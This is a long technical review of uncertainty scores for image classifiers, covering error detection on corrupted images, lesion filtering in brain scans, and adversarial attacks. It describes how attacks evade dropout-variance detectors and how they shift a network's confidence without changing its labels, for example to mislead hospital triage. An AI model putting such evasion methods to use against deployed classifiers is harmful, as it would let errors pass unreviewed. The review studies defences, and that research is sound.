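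| Accuracy on all images | 74% | 50% |
| Share of images accepted | 79% | 54% |
| Accuracy on accepted images | 84% | 75% |
| Share of all errors accepted | about 49% | about 27% |

About half of the errors on clean photographs passed the threshold. The system caught a larger share of the errors on corrupted photographs, but it made so many more that one in four accepted predictions was wrong, compared with about one in six on clean photographs. A threshold that is acceptable on clean data therefore doesn't guarantee the same error rate when the images change.

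With these pretrained networks, repeated predictions barely helped. Among seven scores, the top probability averaged over dropout passes had the best mean rank, 3.3, but three others were at 3.5 or 3.6, including two that need only one prediction. Mutual information was last at 5.1, as one would expect from a score that ignores ambiguity. At the strictest setting, meant to reject only 1% of correct predictions, it accepted 93% of the corrupted photographs, of which 52% were classified correctly. The single network's top probability accepted 79%, of which 61% were classified correctly.

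Networks trained on CIFAR-10 have been tested on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the known classes. The AUROC was lower for the ensemble variance that Sale and colleagues tested than for the top probability of Hein and colleagues' single network. The two results come from different networks, so they can't be used to rank the scores, but they give no reason to assume that an ensemble's variance detects such inputs better.

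Both of Weiss and Tonella's comparisons date from 2022 and used pretrained networks that are small by 2026 standards. Later work, including the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues and the 2026 score by Gillis and colleagues, gives little reason to expect one score to clearly outperform the others. These results do not establish how many errors each score would catch in the largest pretrained classifiers of 2025 and 2026. A threshold's effect can change even between clean and corrupted versions of the same images, so a user would have to measure it again for each new network and each new source of inputs.

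### Lesions in brain scans

These scores are well suited to medical images, because a doctor can check the doubtful cases. Nair and colleagues tested four uncertainty measures, including the variance over dropout passes, on 251 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. Their network marked possible lesions, and for each measure they discarded the most uncertain ones.

Discarding just the most uncertain 2% of lesions improved the results on the rest, whichever score was used. The benefit came from small lesions of 3 to 10 voxels, which made up 40% of the total and on which the network made most of its mistakes. Filtering slightly worsened the results for medium and large lesions because the network made few errors on them, so the filter mostly removed real lesions.

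The comparison is hard to interpret because of how Nair and colleagues scored whole lesions. They added up the logarithms of the uncertainties at each lesion's points. These logarithms are usually negative, so a larger lesion gets a lower total even if its points are just as uncertain. For example, if every point has an uncertainty of 0.1, a lesion of 5 points scores −11.5 and one of 50 points scores −115. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this is why small lesions come out as more uncertain. All four totals depend on size, which may also partly explain why filtering with each of the four measures removed nearly the same lesions. The experiment supports using uncertainty to filter small lesions, but it is weak evidence that dropout variance is as informative as the other measures.

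### Adversarial examples close to the decision boundary

Some scores detect adversarial examples almost perfectly, at least when the attacks stop early. Zhang and colleagues took 9,000 correctly classified images for each of four networks and altered them with four attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (which repeats the first method in smaller steps), DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They measured how well each score separates the altered images from the originals. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC over the four attacks.

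| Network and images | One minus gap | Passes that disagree with the original network | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.82–0.87 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.86–0.92 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.85–0.88 |
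| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.79–1.00 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.77–0.86 | 0.68–0.74 | 0.67–0.72 |

The simple gap between the top two probabilities had the highest AUROC in every case. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the attacks work. An attack lowers the true class's probability step by step and stops as soon as another class overtakes it, for example at 0.51 to 0.49, which leaves the image just across the boundary between the two classes. For ResNet-20, the average gap was 0.945 on the original images and 0.016 after the Carlini–Wagner attack.

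Dropout passes tend to undo such a narrow change. After the same attack, an average of 87% of the passes disagreed with the full ResNet-20's label. This explains why the share of passes that disagree with the full network worked better than the ordinary variation ratio, which is zero if all the passes agree on the true class.

The gap clearly failed only for DeepFool on MobileNet, with an AUROC of 0.79. The altered images had an average gap of 0.415, so many lay well past the boundary. Software-testing tools that change images at random also tend to push them well past it. On ResNet-20, the misclassified images they produced had average gaps between 0.39 and 0.57. Zhang and colleagues could also search deliberately for wrong predictions with a large gap and little disagreement, which both scores would miss.

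Weiss and Tonella conclude from this that adversarial examples make a misleading test of how well a score finds ordinary errors. The original DeepGini study used adversarial examples and reported an APFD above 98% on digits, while Weiss and Tonella found 87.8% on corrupted digits. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also makes detection easier, because its unaltered images are all correctly classified. In use, a detector would also receive ordinary errors, which often have a small gap too, and would raise false alarms on them.

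### Adversarial examples with high confidence

Smith and Gal got nearly the opposite result for entropy when they attacked a classifier of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer, and trained only the new part. They computed each score from 20 dropout passes. The detector was tested on separating attacked images from both unaltered test images and copies with random noise added.

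They used the basic iterative method, a variant of it that builds up momentum from step to step, and the one-step fast gradient method. With a limit of 5 on the change to each pixel, the AUROCs were:

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Mutual information, only where the label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
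| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 0.669 |
| Fast gradient | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 0.497 |

An AUROC of 0.071 means that the attacked image had lower entropy than the natural one in about 93% of pairs, so the network was usually more confident about attacked images. With two classes, every step that raises the loss on "cat" also raises the probability of "dog", so an attack that continues after the label has changed keeps raising the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Smith and Gal add that many of the natural photographs seemed ambiguous to the network, which raised their entropy.

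Flagging images with unusually low entropy, rather than high entropy, would detect some adversarial examples well but miss others. Against the basic iterative method, it would give an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.728 for mutual information. But it would fail badly on the images of Zhang and colleagues, where predictive entropy was higher after an attack, including one with the same basic iterative method. Whether a classifier is uncertain or confident about an adversarial example depends on where the attack stops, which the defender does not control.

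Mutual information had an AUROC above 0.5 against both iterative attacks, so attacked images tended to score higher than clean ones. An AUROC of 0.73 is still too low to detect attacks reliably, because the attacked image has the lower score in more than a quarter of pairs. Against the fast gradient method, mutual information was no better than chance once Smith and Gal removed the attacked images whose label had not changed. Doubling the limit to 10 did not make detection easier, with AUROCs of 0.708, 0.661 and 0.529 for the three attacks.

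Smith and Gal did not test mean variance in this experiment. They support it only through a derivation that links it to mutual information, and that link is weak here. With two classes, the same variance corresponds to about five times as much mutual information when the average top probability is 0.95 as when it is 0.5. The network was unusually confident about the attacked images, so mean variance would probably have ranked them lower than mutual information did. The AUROC of 0.728 therefore does not apply to mean variance.

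The experiment also gives little evidence that dropout protects a network from attack. Smith and Gal write that dropout networks are harder to attack, but the basic iterative method changed the label of 90% of images with dropout on and 76% with dropout off. The network was also less accurate with dropout on, which Smith and Gal attribute to a high dropout rate or to their way of retraining, so comparing the two success rates does not isolate the effect of dropout on robustness.

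They suggest that attacks may still succeed because they can search for confident regions like those found on the map of digit images. Their evidence that pooling several dropout networks helps came only from looking at the map. They did not test whether the pooled networks would detect more attacked images of cats and dogs.

### Dropout variance against an informed attacker

The detector that made dropout variance popular for this purpose combined it with an estimate of how densely the training examples surround an input in the network's last hidden layer. Feinman and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They reasoned that adversarial examples lie away from the natural images and that each measure would catch some examples that the other misses. A logistic regression on the two measures had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, with normal and noisy images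 as the negative cases. Because this result is for the combination, it gives little indication of how well dropout variance would do alone. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the method works only for networks with dropout, which many newer networks had replaced with other techniques.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, test variance most directly. Their version of the dropout detector uses the summed variance over repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the examples from their own strong attack when the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

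A detection rate has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting both. If a detector catches 95% of attacked images but also flags 5% of natural ones, and one image in a thousand is an attack, only about 2% of the images it flags will be attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists their other recommendations, which include using strong attacks and testing on more than MNIST.

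In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) studied how well a variance threshold could detect altered MNIST digits, using Gaussian processes that very wide neural networks approach in the limit. In their examples, more training data made detection easier, but more complex architectures could make it harder, which is another reason to be careful with results from small networks.

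Carlini and Wagner then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They built the detector into the loss that the attack optimises, so that the attack searched for misclassified images with low variance. It fooled both the network and the detector 98% of the time. Dropout was still harder to evade than the other nine detectors in their study, because its randomness forced the attacker to change the image more.

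## How adversarial inputs and adversarial training change the scores

An attacker can also change the uncertainty score without changing the predicted label. Suppose a hospital's software acts on confident diagnoses and sends doubtful ones to a doctor. Small input changes that raise the uncertainty scores of ordinary cases would give doctors many needless checks, while changes that lower the scores of doubtful cases would let errors through without review. Someone who monitors only the software's accuracy would notice neither attack, because the labels stay the same.

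### Changing the score without changing the label

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, describe an attack designed to change a network's confidence without changing its predicted label. It computes the gradient of the network's top probability with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount to lower that probability if the prediction is correct and raise it if the prediction is wrong. If the label changes, the attack halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. This moves correctly classified images closer to the boundary between classes and misclassified images further from it.

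The damage is measured as the error rate among the most confident share of predictions, averaged over all possible shares. Ranking the predictions at random gives the network's overall error rate, and a good ranking gives a much lower value. The table shows results on ImageNet for an attacker with full access to the network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network and score | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
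|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, top probability | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| Five ResNet-50s, averaged top probability | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged top probability | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |
| MobileNetV2, top probability | 0.090 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
| MobileNetV2, variance over ten dropout passes, attack on the top probability | 0.120 | 0.371 | 0.624 |
| MobileNetV2, variance over ten dropout passes, attack on the variance | 0.120 | 0.322 | 0.453 |

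The single ResNet-50 is wrong on 24% of the images, so a random order would give 0.24, and an order with every error at the top would give 0.58. The attack reversed the ranking almost completely at a limit of 0.005, which is slightly more than one level on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale. For another network, EfficientNet-B0, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The smaller limit is about an eighth of a brightness level. Rounding to whole levels would erase a change that small, so an attack at this limit works only if the attacker can feed unrounded values to the network.

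Averaging several networks roughly halved the error rate under the smallest changes but gave little protection at 0.005. The last two rows test mean variance most closely, because their score is the variance of the class probabilities over dropout passes. This score ranked errors less well than the top probability even before the attack, and it broke down just as badly under it. This is expected, because dropout passes tend to disagree near a class boundary and agree far from it. Attacks aimed at the variance itself did less damage than attacks aimed at the top probability. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the top probability gives the attacker more direct control over the distance to the boundary.

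The attack requires the true labels, but an attacker could substitute the predictions of another accurate model or do without labels. To bankrupt a lender, for example, an attacker would only need to raise the model's confidence in every loan approval and lower it in every refusal. The attacker doesn't need full access to the model either. When the changes were computed on ten other networks and limited to 0.05, the average error rate for EfficientNet-B0 rose from 0.069 to 0.301.

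### The uncertainty span

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measure how far any such attack could move the score. They take the highest and the lowest entropy that an attacker can reach by changing an input within the limit $\varepsilon$, and call the difference the uncertainty span:

$$S(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr) - \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} H\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

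Here $f(x)$ is the network's softmax output and $H$ is its entropy. The mean uncertainty span is the average of $S(x)$ over the test inputs. An attack may raise some scores and lower others, but it cannot move any score beyond these two extremes. The definition allows the label to change.

Ledda and colleagues estimate the extremes by running 150 steps of PGD twice on each image. One run pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1, and the other pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. PGD may miss the true extremes, so a measured span can be too small but not too large.

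### Why adversarial training should lower certainty

They also give a theoretical argument for two classes, A and B. Suppose that the true probability of A for a certain input is $z$, and that the network outputs $\alpha$. With unlimited data, ordinary training tends to $\alpha = z$. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount $b$, the attack strength, so the expected loss becomes

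$$-z\log(\alpha-b)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-b)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives

$$\frac{z}{\alpha-b}=\frac{1-z}{1-\alpha-b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = z-b(2z-1)$$

For $z = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the output is 0.82 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.471 nats. The output must be less certain because one case in ten has label B. If it stayed at 0.9, the attacker could lower the probability of B from 0.1 to zero, and the loss would be infinite. At 0.82, the attacker can lower it only from 0.18 to 0.08.

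The formula is equivalent to $\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2b)(z-\tfrac12)$. Adversarial training therefore moves the output a fraction $2b$ (here 20%) of the way towards an even split, which raises the entropy for every $z$ except 0.5.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training should protect the uncertainty score against both attacks that raise it and attacks that lower it. For attacks that raise entropy, they note that two-class entropy is highest exactly on the decision boundary, which an attack has to cross to change the label. If attacks can push only a few inputs across the boundary, then only a few can reach maximum entropy. But an input still counts as robust if an attack can lower the probability of its predicted class to 0.51 and no further, even though its entropy is then 0.6929 nats, almost the maximum of 0.6931.

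For attacks that lower entropy, their reason is that an output with higher entropy must fall further to reach any given value. That alone would not narrow the span of entropy an attacker can reach, since a higher start also leaves more room to fall. In the two-class model, the span narrows because entropy changes more slowly with probability near an even split. If the attacker can move the probability by 0.1 either way, an output of 0.9 ranges from 0.8 to 1.0, an entropy span of 0.500 nats. An output of 0.82 ranges from 0.72 to 0.92, an entropy span of only 0.314 nats.

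The derivation assumes unlimited data, two classes, the same attack strength against both labels, and training that reaches its optimum. In a finite training set, most images appear once, with a single label, so $z$ is effectively 1 for that label and the formula gives $1-b$. If the true probability is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.05, the network outputs 0.95, which is still overconfident, but less so than after ordinary training.

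If the attacker can lower A by $b_A$ and B by $b_B$, the same steps give $\alpha = z+(1-z)b_A-z\,b_B$. With $z = 0.9$, $b_A = 0.2$ and $b_B = 0.01$, the output is 0.911, so adversarial training would make the network slightly more certain. Ledda and colleagues rule this out by using the larger of the two strengths for both labels. With more than two classes, entropy no longer peaks at the boundary, because only the top two classes have to tie there. Ledda and colleagues present the theory as a guide for research, not an exact account of real networks.

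### Measurements on 23 robust networks

The experiments used 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist adversarial examples. They used 8,000 test images from each data set and limited adversarial changes to 8 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet.

Ledda and colleagues also measured a signed calibration error, which is calculated like the ECE but keeps the sign of each gap between accuracy and confidence. A positive value means that accuracy exceeds confidence, so the network is underconfident. Gaps of opposite sign cancel out. The table gives six examples.

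| Network | Accuracy / robust accuracy | Mean span (nats) | Signed error, unaltered images | Signed error, entropy lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% / 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% / 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% / 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
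| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% / 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% / 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

On unaltered images, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident, as the theory predicts. The attack that lowers entropy made nine of the 23 overconfident. The spans ran from 0.335 to 0.920 nats on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.303, and from 1.348 to 2.272 on ImageNet, where it is 6.908. Another CIFAR-10 network had a span of 0.149, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable. Networks of its type tend to obscure the gradients that attacks rely on, so the span may be small only because PGD failed.

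The comparison includes no ordinarily trained networks, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training narrows the span. A small span also doesn't prove that a score is good, because a network that always returned equal probabilities would have a span of zero. The ResNet-18 in the first row is closer to that case than its accuracy of about 86% suggests, because its signed error of 0.39 implies an average confidence of only about 47%.

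The other CIFAR-10 networks show the same pattern. Across the 14 with reliable spans, the published values give a rank correlation of 0.84 between a small span and underconfidence on unaltered images, but only 0.44 between a small span and high robust accuracy. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from less confident predictions, as in the two-class example, rather than more stable ones. The corresponding correlations for the eight ImageNet networks are 0.58 and 0.55, but eight networks are too few to separate the two explanations.

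Vague predictions are a problem for a system that ranks cases by uncertainty. For four of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the entropies of unaltered images were mostly between 0.6 and 1.8 nats. The networks' mean spans of 0.35 to 0.38 nats cover almost a third of that range, so an attacker could still change the ranking of many images.

### Unfamiliar inputs and a conflicting result

For six of the CIFAR-10 networks, Ledda and colleagues tested whether entropy could distinguish 800 unfamiliar images from 8,000 familiar ones. The unfamiliar images were either handwritten digits or pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes. They then lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images only, with a limit of 8.

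| AUROC of entropy | Similar classes, unaltered | Similar classes, attacked | Digits, unaltered | Digits, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks | 0.816–0.836 | 0.642–0.676 | 0.602–0.777 | 0.541–0.745 |
| WideResNet-28-10 with the largest span | 0.840 | 0.348 | 0.943 | 0.914 |

For the five networks, the attack weakened detection but did not reverse it. Ledda and colleagues contrast this with their earlier work on undefended networks, where small changes to unfamiliar images could make a network more certain about them than about any familiar image. But the five networks were poor at recognising digits as unfamiliar even without an attack. The sixth was much better at this, but after the attack it gave an unfamiliar picture from a similar class lower entropy than a familiar picture in about 65% of pairs. An attacker who also raised the entropy of the familiar images could weaken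 detection further.

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked one adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 and found no significant benefit from the training, though their figures are less clear-cut. At a limit of 0.0005, the average error rate over all shares was 0.145 with adversarial training and 0.292 without it. At 0.005, the benefit had disappeared, with rates of 0.570 and 0.553. The training method they tested is mainly a way to improve ordinary accuracy, unlike the methods behind most RobustBench networks. They also measured the ranking of right and wrong predictions, which can collapse even if no score changes much. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows that adversarial training keeps errors at the bottom of a confidence ranking.

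Galil and El-Yaniv suggest training on inputs altered by their own attack or by smaller changes. According to Ledda and colleagues, Obadinma and colleagues later proposed a defence of this kind, which trains the classifier on inputs altered to make its confidence as wrong as possible.

### Adversarial training with several members

Each of the 23 RobustBench networks gives a single prediction per image, so the spans don't show how far an attacker could move mean variance or mutual information. The two-class formula suggests that adversarial training could lower mean variance. If every member followed it with the same $b$, each member's distance from an even split would be multiplied by $1-2b$, and mean variance by $(1-2b)^2$. With $b = 0.1$, the opposed pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would become (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82), and its mean variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. The members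 would still favor opposite classes, but a threshold set on an ordinary ensemble might no longer flag the input. None of the experiments described here tests this prediction.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had used adversarial training for a different purpose, to make a deep ensemble's predictions smoother. A good prediction should change little when a training image is altered slightly, but there are far too many possible directions of change to check them all. They therefore used one step of the fast gradient sign method to alter each image in a direction that raises the loss, limiting the change to 1% of the input range. They trained each network on both the original and altered images.

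Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy, log loss and squared error on MNIST at every ensemble size, and by more than training with changes in a random direction. On house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added networks. When they gave the digit ensemble pictures of letters, adversarial training slightly raised its predictive entropy, which should be high for unknown classes. They concluded that adversarial training helps on some data sets but is not always necessary. They limited the change to each pixel to about a third of the usual 8 levels and left half of the training images unaltered, so these results don't conflict with the strong underconfidence of the RobustBench networks.

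In the master's thesis *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, Manunza (2021) measured disagreement between members for two small MNIST networks trained on images altered by ten steps of PGD. One was a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from learned distributions, and the other used Monte Carlo dropout. His epistemic score comes from the covariance matrix of the member predictions. The diagonal of this matrix contains the variance for each class, and mean variance is the average of those values.

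In both networks, this score was higher on the altered training images than on unaltered validation images. In the dropout network, so were predictive entropy and mutual information. Manunza takes this as a link between adversarial training and uncertainty, but the comparison changes the inputs, not the training method. It indicates that adversarially trained networks are less certain about altered images, but does not show how the training changed their scores on unaltered ones.

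Smith and Gal observed that attacks lowered the predictive entropy of an ordinarily trained network. The difference makes sense if adversarial training limits how much an attack can change the network's output. In the two-class example, an attack that lowers the correct class's probability from 0.82 to 0.72 raises entropy from 0.471 to 0.593 nats without changing the label. The same attack on an ordinary network might move the image far past the decision boundary, into a region where the network is confident again.

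More recent work uses Bayesian networks instead of single networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on several kinds of attacked images, sometimes mixed equally with unaltered ones. Its test attacks include one that maximises predictive entropy. It plots accuracy and log loss under attack, but these do not show how much the entropy changed.

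In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attack the averaged prediction of a Bayesian model directly. The attacker chooses a target distribution over the labels, such as an even one to raise uncertainty or a concentrated one to lower it, and changes the input to reduce the KL divergence between the target and the averaged prediction. The attack requires only random draws from the model, and a correction keeps the gradient estimate unbiased even with few draws. Arce and colleagues report that their attacks on predictive uncertainty were notably effective, so averaging over random members does not by itself protect the score.

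Their method controls the averaged prediction, which determines predictive entropy but not disagreement among the members. To control mean variance as well, the attacker would have to include the members' spread in the objective, as Carlini and Wagner did for dropout.

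## Choosing training inputs by their uncertainty

Attacks that raise a network's uncertainty can also generate training data. Standard adversarial training alters images to raise the loss, whereas *Improving Generalization via Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022) alters them to raise the network's entropy. Uncertainty can also be used to choose which examples to alter. A study of children's heart recordings alters only the recordings on which the network is most uncertain.

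### Climbing the entropy

Starting from an unaltered training image $x$ with label $y$, the search takes PGD steps of size $\alpha$, but follows the gradient of the entropy $H$ of the network's softmax output $f(x)$ instead of the gradient of the loss:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta H\bigl(f(x+\delta^{t})\bigr)\right)$$

where $\delta^t$ is the change after $t$ steps and $\Pi$ enforces the limit $\varepsilon$. The network then trains on $x+\delta$ with the original label $y$, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The label plays no part in the search itself, only in the update of the weights.

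Pagliardini and colleagues draw the number of steps at random for each image, up to a chosen maximum. This spreads the altered images along the path between the original and the point of highest entropy. They use two versions of the training loss. One includes only the altered images, and the other adds their loss, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, to the loss on the unaltered ones:

$$L\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\lambda L\bigl(f(x+\delta),y\bigr)$$

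With one network, each step costs about as much as a step of PGD.

### How climbing entropy differs from climbing the loss

The difference is clearest with two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the logit for A relative to B, so that the probability of A is $p=\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an input with label A, the gradients of the entropy and the loss are

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,\sigma'(z), \qquad \frac{d}{dz}(-\log p)=-(1-p)$$

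The slope of the sigmoid, $\sigma'(z)=p(1-p)$, is always positive, so the sign of the entropy gradient depends only on the sign of $z$ and reverses at the decision boundary, $z=0$. But the loss gradient is negative everywhere, so lowering $z$ always raises the loss.

| Logit $z$ | Probability of A | Entropy gradient | Loss gradient, label A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.20 | −0.27 |
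| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.73 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.88 |

A search that maximizes the loss continues past the boundary until it reaches the limit, while one that maximizes the entropy turns back after crossing. Because its steps have a fixed size, the entropy search ends up moving back and forth within about one step of the boundary.

Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with one training input of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2. The best boundary is halfway between them, at 1, but the network's current boundary is at 0.6. Each search moves an input in steps of 0.1, up to an oversized limit of 3. After 30 steps that increase the loss, the A input is at 3 and the B input is at −1. A network with a single boundary that learns these altered inputs will misclassify both originals.

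Changing the inputs to increase the entropy moves the A input to 0.6 in six steps and the B input to 0.6 in fourteen, where both stay. With a random number of steps, the altered A inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.6 and the B inputs between 0.6 and 1.9. No altered input has crossed the boundary, and because the B inputs are spread more widely, the boundary can move towards 1.

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that this matters because the distance between classes varies across a data set. If the closest A and B inputs are 0.2 apart in one region and 4 apart in another, a search that climbs the loss needs a limit below 0.1 to keep every altered input on its own side of the midpoint. Such a small limit does little to determine where the boundary runs through the wide gap. A search that climbs the entropy can use a large limit, because it stops earlier where the boundary is close. In their two-dimensional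 examples with a large limit, training with the entropy search kept the learned boundary close to the one with the widest margin, while training with PGD distorted the boundary.

They also altered several CIFAR-10 pictures using 1,000 steps and no limit on the size of the changes. People could still recognise the objects when the search increased the entropy, but often not when it increased the loss.

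The argument has gaps, even with two classes. The search does not go past the network's current boundary, which may be in the wrong place. If the current boundary in the example were at 1.5, the A input could move to 1.5 and keep its label, although it would then be closer to the B input. An input that the network already misclassifies moves towards the boundary from the wrong side, which lowers its loss and makes it easier to learn than the original.

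With more than two classes, entropy no longer peaks at the class boundary, so the search can cross it. For example, moving from (0.51, 0.47, 0.02) to (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) changes the predicted class but still raises entropy from 0.78 to 1.09 nats. Manunza, whose thesis developed an earlier version of the method, used this search to attack an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to zero, so the altered images must have crossed class boundaries. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 99% to about 35%.

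### The convergence theorem

Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that their method moves the boundary towards the best position. The inputs are points on a line, from two separable classes with averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the classifier is a single threshold $\omega_n$. The proof assumes that each altered input lies, on average, halfway between its original position and the threshold. It replaces network training with an oracle, an imaginary procedure that picks a random point between an altered input of one class and an altered input of the other. The threshold then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to that point.

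The average positions of the altered inputs are $(\mu_1+\omega_n)/2$ and $(\mu_2+\omega_n)/2$. The oracle's point is on average halfway between these, so the expected new threshold is

$$\mathbb{E}[\omega_{n+1}\mid\omega_n]=\left(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\right)\omega_n+\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

In the example above, with $\eta=0.5$, the expected threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.70 and then to 0.775, closing a quarter of the remaining distance to 1 each time. The limit $\varepsilon$ does not appear in the formula. By contrast, Pagliardini and colleagues note that climbing the loss fails in this setting if $\varepsilon$ is more than half the distance between the averages, because the altered inputs then swap sides.

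The assumption about average positions fails when the limit is much larger than the distance to the threshold, because many altered inputs then collect at the threshold. With up to 29 steps of 0.1 in the example, the expected threshold still moves in the right direction, but more slowly, reaching only about 0.67.

The midpoint between the class averages also doesn't always give the widest margin, because the margin depends on the inputs closest to the boundary. If class A has inputs at −0.8 and 0.8 and class B has one at 2, the midpoint between the averages is 1, but the margin is widest at 1.4. The theorem describes only the expected threshold, so with a constant $\eta$ individual updates can keep moving the actual threshold around that value.

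The theorem has almost no bearing on deep networks. It assumes an oracle that always picks a point between the two classes, which avoids the main difficulty of training, and the proof does not cover several dimensions, more than two classes or curved boundaries. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that standard training already finds the best boundary in this simple case.

### Robust accuracy

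The main tests used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack. Pagliardini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with data augmentation, which means training on varied copies of the images, such as mirrored or shifted ones. Limits in the table are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to the usual limit of 8 brightness levels.

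| Images | Training method | Training limit | Robust accuracy at 0.01 | Robust accuracy at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | Loss (PGD) | 0.02 | 62.7% | 31.2% |
| | Entropy, altered images only | 0.06 | 64.2% | 33.4% |
| | Entropy, altered and unaltered | 0.05 | 64.9% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | Loss (PGD) | 0.03 | 72.9% | 47.6% |
| | Entropy, altered images only | 0.08 | 76.9% | 37.1% |
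| | Entropy, altered and unaltered | 0.05 | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| House numbers, no augmentation | Loss (PGD) | 0.04 | 75.7% | 43.3% |
| | Entropy, altered images only | 0.04 | 79.3% | 39.7% |
| | Entropy, altered and unaltered | 0.05 | 79.7% | 40.3% |

At the smaller limit, both entropy versions had higher robust accuracy than loss-driven training in all three comparisons. At 0.03, training only on images with raised entropy was 2.2 points better on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, but 3.6 points worse on house numbers and 10.5 points worse on CIFAR-10 with augmentation.

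The result with augmentation is more relevant in practice because it is closer to how people normally train CIFAR-10 networks. Augmentation raised robust accuracy at 0.03 by 16.4 points for loss-driven training, but by only 3.7 points for the altered-images-only version. One possible reason, which the experiments don't test, is that raising entropy already works partly as augmentation, so further variety adds less.

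The weaker results at 0.03 are also consistent with how the method works. To withstand a change of 0.03, a network must correctly classify every image within that distance of the original, including those currently on the wrong side of its boundary. With two classes, changing an image to increase the loss produces such images, and training on them moves the boundary a lot because their loss is large. Images that stop at the boundary move it less, which preserves accuracy on ordinary images but gives less protection against large changes.

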